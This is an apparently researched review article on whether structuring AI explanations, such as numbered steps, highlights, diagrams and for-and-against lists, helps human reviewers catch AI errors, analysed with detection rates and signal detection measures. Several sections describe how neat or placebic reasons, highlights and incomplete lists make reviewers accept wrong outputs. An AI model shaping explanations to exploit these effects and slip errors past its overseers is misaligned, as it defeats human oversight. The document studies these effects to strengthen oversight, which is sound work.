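# Does Structuring Machine Explanations Improve Human Oversight Decisions?

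## What a structured explanation is, and how to tell better detection from greater confidence

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for such oversight where the risks are high, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that it depends on whether the person can reliably detect the system's errors. Many systems also supply an explanation with their output. A structured explanation is one whose parts, order or layout follow a template fixed in advance for all cases. An oversight decision is the person's choice to accept the output, reject it or escalate it to someone else. Designers hope that a good template will help people catch errors, but it could also just make the system look thorough. A study needs measures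 that can distinguish these two effects.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example. A user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that suits a budget and has good food and service. An AI assistant recommends Chateau West. The reviewer sees four candidate restaurants with their price tiers, seven excerpts from customer reviews and the assistant's explanation, and must accept or reject the recommendation. The reviewers in the paper were language models, but a person could do the job with the same information. The right decision is to reject the recommendation, because Chateau West is in price tier 3 of 4 while the other candidates are in tier 2, and one customer complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two".

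In running text, the assistant's explanation might read:

> Chateau West is the best match for this request. Diners like the food and speak well of the staff, and the prices suit someone on a budget.

In a template of numbered steps, the same explanation becomes:

> 1. Requirements: budget, food, service.
> 2. Food at Chateau West: meets the requirement.
> 3. Service at Chateau West: meets the requirement.
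> 4. Budget at Chateau West: meets the requirement.
> 5. Recommendation: Chateau West.

Both versions contain the same false claim about price. In the numbered version the claim has its own line, so a reader who wants to check it knows where to look. That line also looks like a record of a check already done. Theories differ on which effect is stronger. The steps need not match anything the assistant did. Chen and colleagues generated their steps by filling in a form, and their most elaborate version adds a claim that the assistant rechecked the requirement the restaurant fails.

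### The main templates

The simplest template, recommend-and-justify, gives one answer and the reasons for it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on people who had to report illegal social media posts and pick the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. The interface highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale for it. Both versions of the Chateau West explanation also follow this pattern, since every reason in them supports the same answer. Templates can overlap, because numbered steps are often a recommendation with its justification split into parts.

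Sekwenz and colleagues compared this with a for-and-against format. People saw the same candidate provisions, but the interface preselected none of them and gave arguments for and against them. The design follows a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who calls it evaluative AI. In the restaurant case, the $80 meal would appear as a point against Chateau West, and a rival such as Le Sel would have its own entry, with points for and against it.

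Numbered steps usually come from a language model's chain of thought, a step-by-step account of reasoning that the model writes out. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave some radiologists a chain of thought and others a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. A ranked list shows the reader more than one possibility but still presents one as the most likely.

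An evidence-by-hypothesis matrix lists pieces of evidence in rows and possible answers in columns, and each cell records whether that evidence fits that answer. The best-known version is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure for intelligence analysts. In a matrix for the restaurant case, the complaint about the $80 meal would count against Chateau West and have no bearing on the other three. A review that fitted all four restaurants equally well would have the same mark in every cell of its row, so the reader could quickly see that it didn't help them choose.

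Highlights link parts of an explanation to the material it is about. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each quantity in a school mathematics problem one colour, which they used in the problem, in a summary of it and in every step of the machine's solution. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a simpler example. An AI proposes a route out of a maze and explains it either as turn-by-turn directions or as a red line on the maze. A reader can see where the red line crosses a wall, but has to trace the written directions turn by turn to find the same mistake.

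### What a template changes

A template can change an explanation's content, its layout, and what the reader has to do. Experiments often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell why one format did better than another.

In the radiology study, the explanations differed in content as well as layout, because Spitzer and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to produce each format separately for the same 20 patient cases. The plain answers averaged 63 words and were right in 75% of cases. The ranked lists averaged 209 words, with the right diagnosis at the top in 65% of cases and somewhere among the five in 80%. The step-by-step accounts averaged 189 words and were right in 80%. Radiologists who read the steps therefore also got better advice than those who relied on the top of a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues ran further analyses to allow for this, but such adjustments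 cannot fully isolate the effect of layout.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to a comparison in which only the format differs. They broke each solution into labelled facts, steps and calculations, then presented the same pieces as ordinary text, highlighted steps, lines of pseudo-code and a diagram of connected nodes. But the three newer formats also added features, including a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution. If people do better with the diagram than with the text, the cause may be the diagram itself, the summary or the buttons.

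Some changes that look like layout actually add content. In half of their trials, Chen and colleagues tagged every review excerpt with the name of the restaurant it described. The tag adds only a few words and leaves the review unchanged, but without it nobody could tell which of the four restaurants had served the $80 meal.

The reader's task can change while the machine's message stays the same. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared next to the photographs from the start. In another, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. A template can similarly require the reviewer to fill in a box before the machine's verdict appears. Zhou and colleagues also required something like this in every format, since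 anyone who called a solution wrong had to name the faulty step.

### Four outcomes, and confidence

The output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it. Kokje and colleagues name all four combinations, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same scheme.

| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
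|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | Caught error | False alarm (underreliance) |
| Reviewer accepts | Missed error (overreliance) | Appropriate acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, so its rate is 100% minus the detection rate. An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, and it is productive when the machine was wrong. When there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. The radiologists, however, typed their diagnoses freely, so they could replace the machine's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

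The rate at which people accept wrong answers depends heavily on whether it is calculated over all decisions or only those where the AI was wrong. When the AI's answer was on screen from the start, Kokje and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong answer in 2.12% of all decisions. The AI was wrong only 7.5% of the time, so they accepted about 28% of its errors and detected about 72%.

How sure a reviewer feels is a separate measurement. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the reviewer's record, so that about 80% of the decisions a reviewer is 80% sure about are right. If a new template raises average confidence from 70% to 85% while the share of right decisions stays at 70%, its readers have become overconfident, even if no decision has changed. Researchers can detect this only if the confidence ratings work as probabilities. Kokje and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, which can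 show whether people feel surer when they are right but not whether they are too sure. They collected ratings only where the AI had contradicted a person's first answer. Compared with when they made a mistake, people felt surer when they correctly kept their own answer, but not when they correctly switched to the AI's.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a higher detection rate is weak evidence for a template unless the false-alarm rate is also reported. Signal detection theory is the standard way of combining the two rates. Psychologists have long used it to study perception, and Langer and colleagues propose using it for human oversight. In this model, every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The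 reviewer sets a cut-off and rejects any output whose impression exceeds it.

Two numbers describe such a reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average impression from correct ones. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas, which for an oversight decision become:

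d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A higher c means the reviewer accepts outputs more readily.

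Nartker and colleagues study people who overlook an unexpected object in plain view because they are busy with another task. In one experiment, 71% of people shown the object reported something unusual, as did about 7% of those shown no object. That gives a response bias (c) of 0.45, which means people leaned towards answering "no". In another experiment, people who denied noticing an extra line still picked the side of the display it was on 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the "no" answers therefore came from caution rather than blindness. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have partly noticed the problem but not reported it.

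An invented example shows why the formulas are useful. Reviewers who read explanations in template A reject 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. With template B, they reject 70% of wrong outputs and 17% of correct ones.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Template B | 70% | 17% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

B's readers catch ten percentage points more errors than A's. However, B's d′ (1.48) is no better than A's (1.53), and the gap is far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The templates differ in c, and B's readers catch more errors only because they reject more of everything. If A's readers became suspicious enough to reject 17% of correct outputs, the formula predicts that they would catch about 72% of wrong ones. A manager could therefore get B's extra catches by keeping template A and telling reviewers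 to be stricter.

Real displays can shift bias in the same way. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) had 73 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles in a series of missions, with software advice that was right 80% of the time. A fuller display, with graphs of how the software had scored each vehicle, raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%. It made the students more ready to agree, raising c from 0.30 to 0.48, but did not change d′. (Tatasciore and colleagues print these c values with a minus sign because they count an acceptance as the "yes" response, which reverses the sign of c but does not affect d′.) Chen and colleagues' language-model reviewers shifted the other way, toward rejection. As the list of steps grew more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while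 detection across all five models stayed above 99%.

A rise in d′ also needs careful interpretation. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments, they found that the fuller display improved sensitivity because people accepted more correct advice. People were no better at rejecting wrong advice. That is not much of an improvement for a supervisor worried about missed errors, and d′ alone would not have shown this.

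What counts as the signal also matters. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Designs in which an AI recommended an answer left accuracy and d′ about the same as without AI, but lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying the theme was present. This is good evidence that an interface can shift people's cut-off while their accuracy stays about the same. But the signal was a theme in a word puzzle, not an error by the AI, so the result does not show whether people became more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

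The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and they don't work for rates of 0% or 100%, where z has no finite value. Researchers therefore adjust such rates slightly inwards. Nartker and colleagues do this by adding half a case to each of the four cells.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Many studies report only the share of decisions that were right. That figure depends on the base rate, meaning how common errors are among the outputs under review:

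accuracy = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share correct × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Readers using Template B catch 70 of the errors and reject 153 correct outputs, so they make 817 correct decisions. Readers using Template A catch 60 errors and reject 90 correct outputs, so they make 870 correct decisions. Switching from B to A raises accuracy by about five points but lets ten more errors through. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would be right 900 times, more often than either group.

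The stricter cut-off catches ten more errors but raises 63 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed error does more than about six times the harm of a false alarm. Comparing accuracy scores means treating the two mistakes as equally harmful.

The base rate also varies widely between experiments. The table shows the accuracy the two invented templates would have at the error rates of four real studies.

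| Share of outputs that are wrong | Template A | Template B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5%, as in Kokje and colleagues | 87.8% | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| 20%, as in Tatasciore and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| 50%, as in Chen and colleagues | 75.0% | 76.5% | 50.0% |
| 90%, as in Zhou and colleagues | 63.0% | 71.3% | 10.0% |

The ranking reverses once about 41% of outputs are wrong, although readers' ability to spot errors hasn't changed. At the bottom of the table, accuracy instead favors readers who tend to call outputs wrong. Zhou and colleagues showed each participant nine faulty solutions and one sound one, so a participant who called everything wrong would have scored 90%. Requiring participants to name the faulty step guards against this at least partly. But with only one sound solution per participant, the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

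Deployed systems are more likely to sit near the top of the table, where agreeing with the AI more often raises accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes advice-taking with the same two quantities, and in its model a tendency to accept advice improves performance whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that when the AI outperforms people, a rise in accuracy may show that an explanation helped them understand the AI, or only that they trusted it blindly.

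In the face-matching experiment, accuracy and detection moved in opposite directions. People were right in 92.3% of decisions when the AI's answer was on screen from the start, and in 93.2% when they had to answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. That difference was not statistically significant, but on accuracy alone a designer would lean towards making people answer first. However, answering first reduced the share of the AI's errors that people detected from about 72% to about 62%, and Kokje and colleagues found the drop in performance on those cases significant. False alarms fell from about 6% to about 4%. Because the AI's correct answers outnumbered its wrong ones by twelve to one, that small improvement outweighed the lost detections in overall accuracy. Most of the missed errors were cases in which the person's first answer was wrong in the same way as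 the AI's, so no disagreement prompted a second look.

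## Why structure might help, and why it might mislead

Checking a machine's answer takes effort, and the answer is usually right. A person who skips the check may have sensibly judged that it wasn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that much overreliance comes from such judgments, so a template that makes errors easy to find should reduce it. However, a template also changes how reliable an answer looks, which could lead people to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

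### Making a check worth the effort

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit model, a reviewer can either rely on the AI or engage with the task, by solving it alone or by checking what the AI produced. People choose the option with the higher subjective utility, meaning the benefits they expect from it minus costs such as time and mental effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the model in words, but a simple formula captures the main idea. A check is worthwhile when

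p × v × B > k

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, v is the chance that a check exposes the error, B is the value of a right decision, and k is the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, every check exposes the error, and a right answer earns 50 cents. A check is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent. (The formula assumes that a reviewer who finds an error can then supply the right answer.)

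A template can reduce the effort of checking an output or make the check more useful. It can also make the output look more reliable, so that the reviewer underestimates the chance that it is wrong and stops checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests, so blindly following it offered no advantage. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

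The first experiment varied maze size from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the others also saw its route highlighted. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes too, so explanations may reduce overreliance only when doing the task is much harder than checking the AI's answer.

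In the second experiment, some people saw a highlighted route and others got the same route as a list of written directions. Those with written directions accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who had no explanation. This is good evidence that layout matters, since both versions described the same route.

The third experiment made errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But a real system that could detect the illegal step could discard the route, so designers can rarely count on such a clear signal.

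The remaining experiments were about benefits. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent for each correct maze. In the last experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or accept less to also see an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted routes than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones. People therefore seem to value easier checking, as the model predicts.

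Mazes suit this theory unusually well because anyone who follows the route will find the mistake. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

### Whether a check can settle the question

An explanation can be easy to read and still give the reader no way to tell whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail for this reason, and that they improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. It compares a maze route to the solution of a hard computational problem, which may take a very long search to find but little time to check.

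Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They classify five of the explanations as allowing verification, and the team did better with all five. It did better with only three of the other 24, and in those three cases it also did better when people saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

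The same explanation format can help a reader verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. Suppose an AI answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. If the review ends in disappointment, the reader would have to read all of it to find out. Fok and Weld call such errors plausible but wrong. Some predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, can't be verified when they are made.

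In the Chateau West example, the numbered line on budget includes no evidence the reader can check. If the template required that line to include each restaurant's price tier, the reader could see the mistake at once, but the improvement would come from the evidence rather than the numbering.

Fok and Weld also point out that explanations could increase false alarms, because a reader who spots a bad reason may reject a correct answer. In the maze, an illegal route to an exit doesn't prove that there is no legal one. But they argue that an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to describe how the machine reached its answer. A route that a person can check is useful even if the machine found the exit in some other way.

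### Evidence for more than one answer

Fok and Weld suggest a variation on the maze in which three exits all work and the AI must pick the nearest. Showing only the route to the recommended exit would barely help, because the reader has nothing to compare it with. They expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. Readers can verify a claim that one option is the best only by comparing it with the others, and this applies to the claim that Chateau West is "the best match."

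Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, also argues for the for-and-against format, drawing on the psychology of decision-making. He imagines two friends. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and Miller argues that this encourages people to fixate on one answer. Even an explanation of why A is better than B usually presents only the evidence that favours A.

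Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, leaves the choice of hypothesis to the person. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three likely ones, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

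The proposal draws on research into how experts think. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people opposing evidence, but the trainees looked for that evidence themselves. A template that lists it for them might not produce the same habit.

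Miller's article reports no experiment. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) later tested a version of his proposal that generated evidence for and against each hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than with a recommendation and its explanation, but they also rejected slightly more of the AI's correct advice. Sekwenz and colleagues have since tried the idea with people reporting illegal posts.

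Miller expects the format to take more mental effort, and he accepts that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He recommends the format for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore. The clinical case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for experts with time to weigh the options, but notes that many people may prefer a simple recommendation. A reviewer who has to clear hundreds of alerts in a shift makes frequent decisions and has little time for each.

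### Answering before the advice appears

Other designs keep the explanation the same but change when people see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) start from the theory that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts and only occasionally reason slowly. They suspect that people rarely assess each explanation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit when people make a decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause.

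Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the conventional designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise.

| When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient | Conventional designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
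|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose the AI's ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Person chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs raised the detection rate for AI errors from 36% to 52%. But many people who rejected the AI's wrong choice replaced it with another wrong one, and on the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI did far better than either group. Across all questions, people scored almost the same with the two types of design (56% and 57%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points judging from the averages. Some of the gain probably came from people being more willing to reject the AI's advice in general. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

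Later experiments are less encouraging about making people answer first. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching study, answering first lowered the detection rate, largely because the review ended whenever the person and the AI agreed. In Buçinca and colleagues' version, by contrast, everyone saw the AI's suggestion and could reconsider.

Even then, people may not look closely at an answer they already agree with. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this second stage, and they took about 46% less time when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation. Everyone who saw it had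 already given the same answer as the AI, and only 13% followed the instruction. They concede that they hid it too well, but the result still suggests that few people read that explanation to the end.

Time alone is a poor guide to how well people check. People took about twice as long to consider a suggestion with highlighting as one with no explanation, three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with written text, although all three formats presented the same kind of information. But final answers that took more than 20 seconds were right less often (67%) than those that took under two seconds (75%), perhaps because people spent longer on the harder cases.

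### Reasons that contain no information

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a library photocopier. (She is not the Langer whose work on human oversight appears earlier.) When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. Adding "because I have to make copies" raised this to 93%, almost the same as the 94% who agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Researchers call such an empty reason placebic. The empty reason no longer helped when the person had 20 pages to copy, which fits the idea that people think harder when more is at stake.

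*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. One group received no explanations. Another received empty ones, such as that the recommendation was best because the algorithm had calculated it. A third received explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values. Both groups with explanations generally gave higher trust ratings than the group without. Four out of ten people in each group with explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without them did.

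If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for templates, because a template ensures that every output includes reasons, however weak. Readers would then assume errors are less likely and check less. But ten people per group is too few to establish the effect, and all of them had a background in information technology.

Explanations may also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Participants tended to stick with their own intuitions, and a specific reason may have given them something to disagree with, which a reason like "because the algorithm calculated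 it" does not.

### Neatness as a sign of quality

People might also trust an orderly explanation more because it is easy to read. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements, such as claims that a town was in a certain country, in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easier-to-read statements true. By the same logic, a false claim on its own numbered line could seem more credible than the same claim in a dense paragraph.

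That experiment used isolated statements rather than AI explanations, and the evidence on fuller AI displays is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues' fuller display made people more willing to agree, but it also gave them more information. Chen and colleagues' elaborate steps made language-model reviewers more willing to reject. People may plausibly mistake neatness for quality, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of easier checking.

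### What the list leaves out

A template also determines which questions the reader considers. The classic evidence comes from a 1978 study of fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition system, vandalism and a category for all other problems. People estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

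Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. They should have moved those failures into "all other problems", raising that category from about 8% to about 47%. They raised it only to 14% and spread most of the missing failures across the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better but still raised the category by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still failed to adjust completely.

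Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made people give it more weight. A template that divides one argument for an answer into several lines could have the same effect.

The numbered Chateau West explanation has a gap of this kind. The user asked for a French restaurant, but the first step lists only budget, food and service. A careful reader could check every line without asking whether the restaurant is French. Lists of possible answers carry the same risk. In Spitzer and colleagues' radiology study, a fifth of the ranked lists omitted the right diagnosis, and Miller's skin-lesion tool would steer a doctor away from any condition it had wrongly filtered out. Adding a line for "something else" may not be enough, since the shortened fault tree had one too.

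### Predicted effects on reviewers

A real template will usually trigger several of these mechanisms at once. The numbered steps might make the price claim easier to find, make it look more credible and distract from the question of cuisine. Measuring sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) can help separate these effects. Easier or more decisive checks should raise d′. If reasons or neat formatting only make people more trusting, c should rise while d′ stays about the same.

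The table lists each mechanism's predicted effects compared with a plain recommendation. Some predictions come directly from the studies above, while others, especially those about confidence, are inferred from how each mechanism is supposed to work.

| Mechanism | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checking | Rises, mainly on hard tasks | Falls or stays the same | Each check is shorter, but people make more of them | Matches accuracy more closely |
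| Verifiable evidence | Rises if the reader knows enough to judge the evidence | Falls, except where a right answer has a faulty explanation | Falls compared with solving the task alone | Rises for right decisions |
| Evidence for and against several answers | Rises | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls when the evidence is balanced |
| Answering before seeing advice | Rises when the person's first answer differs from the AI's, but may fall when both make the same error | Rises if people cling to their own answers | Rises, though people skim when the AI agrees | Rises after agreement, even if both are wrong |
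| Mere presence of reasons | Falls | Falls | Falls, apart from reading time | Rises whether or not the decision is right |
| Neatness and ease of reading | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises whether or not the decision is right |
| Apparent completeness | Falls for errors the template doesn't cover | Little change | Falls, because people stop at the end of the list | Rises even when something important is missing |

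## Experiments that change the form of a machine's reasoning

Researchers have begun to present a language model's chain of thought in different ways and count how many errors people catch. A diagram of the reasoning helped students find mistakes in mathematics solutions, but coloured highlights led other students to accept more wrong answers. Other experiments partly explain these conflicting results by testing which flaws readers overlook and how adding an explanation or sources to an answer affects them.

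### Steps, pseudo-code and diagrams

Zhou and colleagues tested their four formats on undergraduates from two American universities. They recruited 129 and analysed 125, after excluding four whose average times were implausibly short or long. Each student saw one format and checked ten solutions to school word problems, with no time limit per solution. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong unit or a missing step.

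| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three newer formats did significantly better than ordinary text, both on verdicts and on locating the faulty step, though the results for highlighted steps were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The three formats' verdict scores did not differ significantly from one another, so the diagram's lead may be due to chance.

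The verdict scores cover all ten solutions, including the sound one, so they aren't strictly the error detection rates that Zhou and colleagues call them. They still put limits on the true detection rates. If every student who read ordinary text accepted the sound solution, the group caught about 71% of the errors. If none of them accepted it, they caught about 82%. For the diagram, the limits are 84% and 95%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the students with the diagram caught more errors, however either group judged the sound solution. The ranges for highlighted steps and pseudo-code both overlap with the range for text.

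Greater suspicion alone probably does not explain this, because students with the diagram were also far better at identifying which of the four to seven steps in each solution was wrong.

With only one sound solution, the experiment still barely measures false alarms. Zhou and colleagues chose this design because a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people out.

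The statistics also seem to contain a mistake. Before comparing pairs of formats, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the four groups differed at all. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, for locating the faulty step and for time. Three different measurements would almost never produce the same figure, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The claim about time is the most doubtful, because no pair of formats differed significantly in speed. The case for the newer formats depends on the pairwise tests for verdicts and location, which each have their own figures.

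The three newer formats look quite different, but all of them beat ordinary text and none clearly beat the others. Much of the gain may therefore come from the added features they share, such as the summary and the matching colours. Most students gave neutral or positive ratings to every one of these features, so their opinions don't help identify which ones mattered.

The experiment also can't show which types of error a format makes easier to find. The formats did not differ significantly on any of the nine types taken alone. Because the newer formats scored somewhat higher on most types, Zhou and colleagues infer that the benefit is general. But each student saw only one error of each type, which is too little data to tell whether a diagram helps with, for example, a missing step.

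Later work has also had trouble isolating the effect of format. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares several representations of reasoning on the same problems, but each came from its own prompt, so length, wording and level of detail varied as well as layout. Other researchers have mostly measured how a format feels to use. Users of the step-by-step interface in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rated it more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 people understood a model's long reasoning better from a structured visualisation than from the raw text, and found the visualisation less work. Neither finding measures error detection, and people can like a format that makes them miss more errors.

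### Highlights on the same words

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The language model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning, with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. The interface turns the tags into colours so a reader can trace a number in the reasoning back to the question.

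To test the effect on people, Nguyen and colleagues took 60 right and 60 wrong answers that models had written in this way. Half were for mathematics word problems and half for questions about a passage of text. They made the plain version by removing the tags, so the wording was identical, which makes this a much cleaner test of layout than the comparison of diagrams and text. Each of the 63 participants, all students, judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

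| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Highlights made people about a quarter faster and more accurate on correct answers, but people also missed far more of the wrong ones. The last two rows apply the signal detection formulas to the group averages. For plain text, z(72.2%) is 0.59 and z(21.2%) is −0.80, so d′ is 0.59 + 0.80 = 1.39 and c is −½ (0.59 − 0.80), or about 0.11. For highlights, z(54.8%) is 0.12 and z(15.5%) is −1.01, so d′ is about 1.14 and c is about 0.45.

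People with highlights were therefore more willing to accept answers, and they may also have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If readers of plain text had been lenient enough to reject only 15.5% of correct answers, the model predicts that they would still have caught about 65% of the wrong ones, compared with the 55% that readers of highlights caught.

These figures are rough because the groups were small and calculating d′ from averaged rates doesn't give the same result as calculating it for each person. Nguyen and colleagues report a spread with each average. If these spreads are standard deviations across users, and the two groups were about the same size, the fall in detection is about two and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. The gain on correct answers is smaller than its standard error, so the harm is better established than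 the benefit. By the same calculation, the rise in c is probably real, but the fall in d′ could easily be chance.

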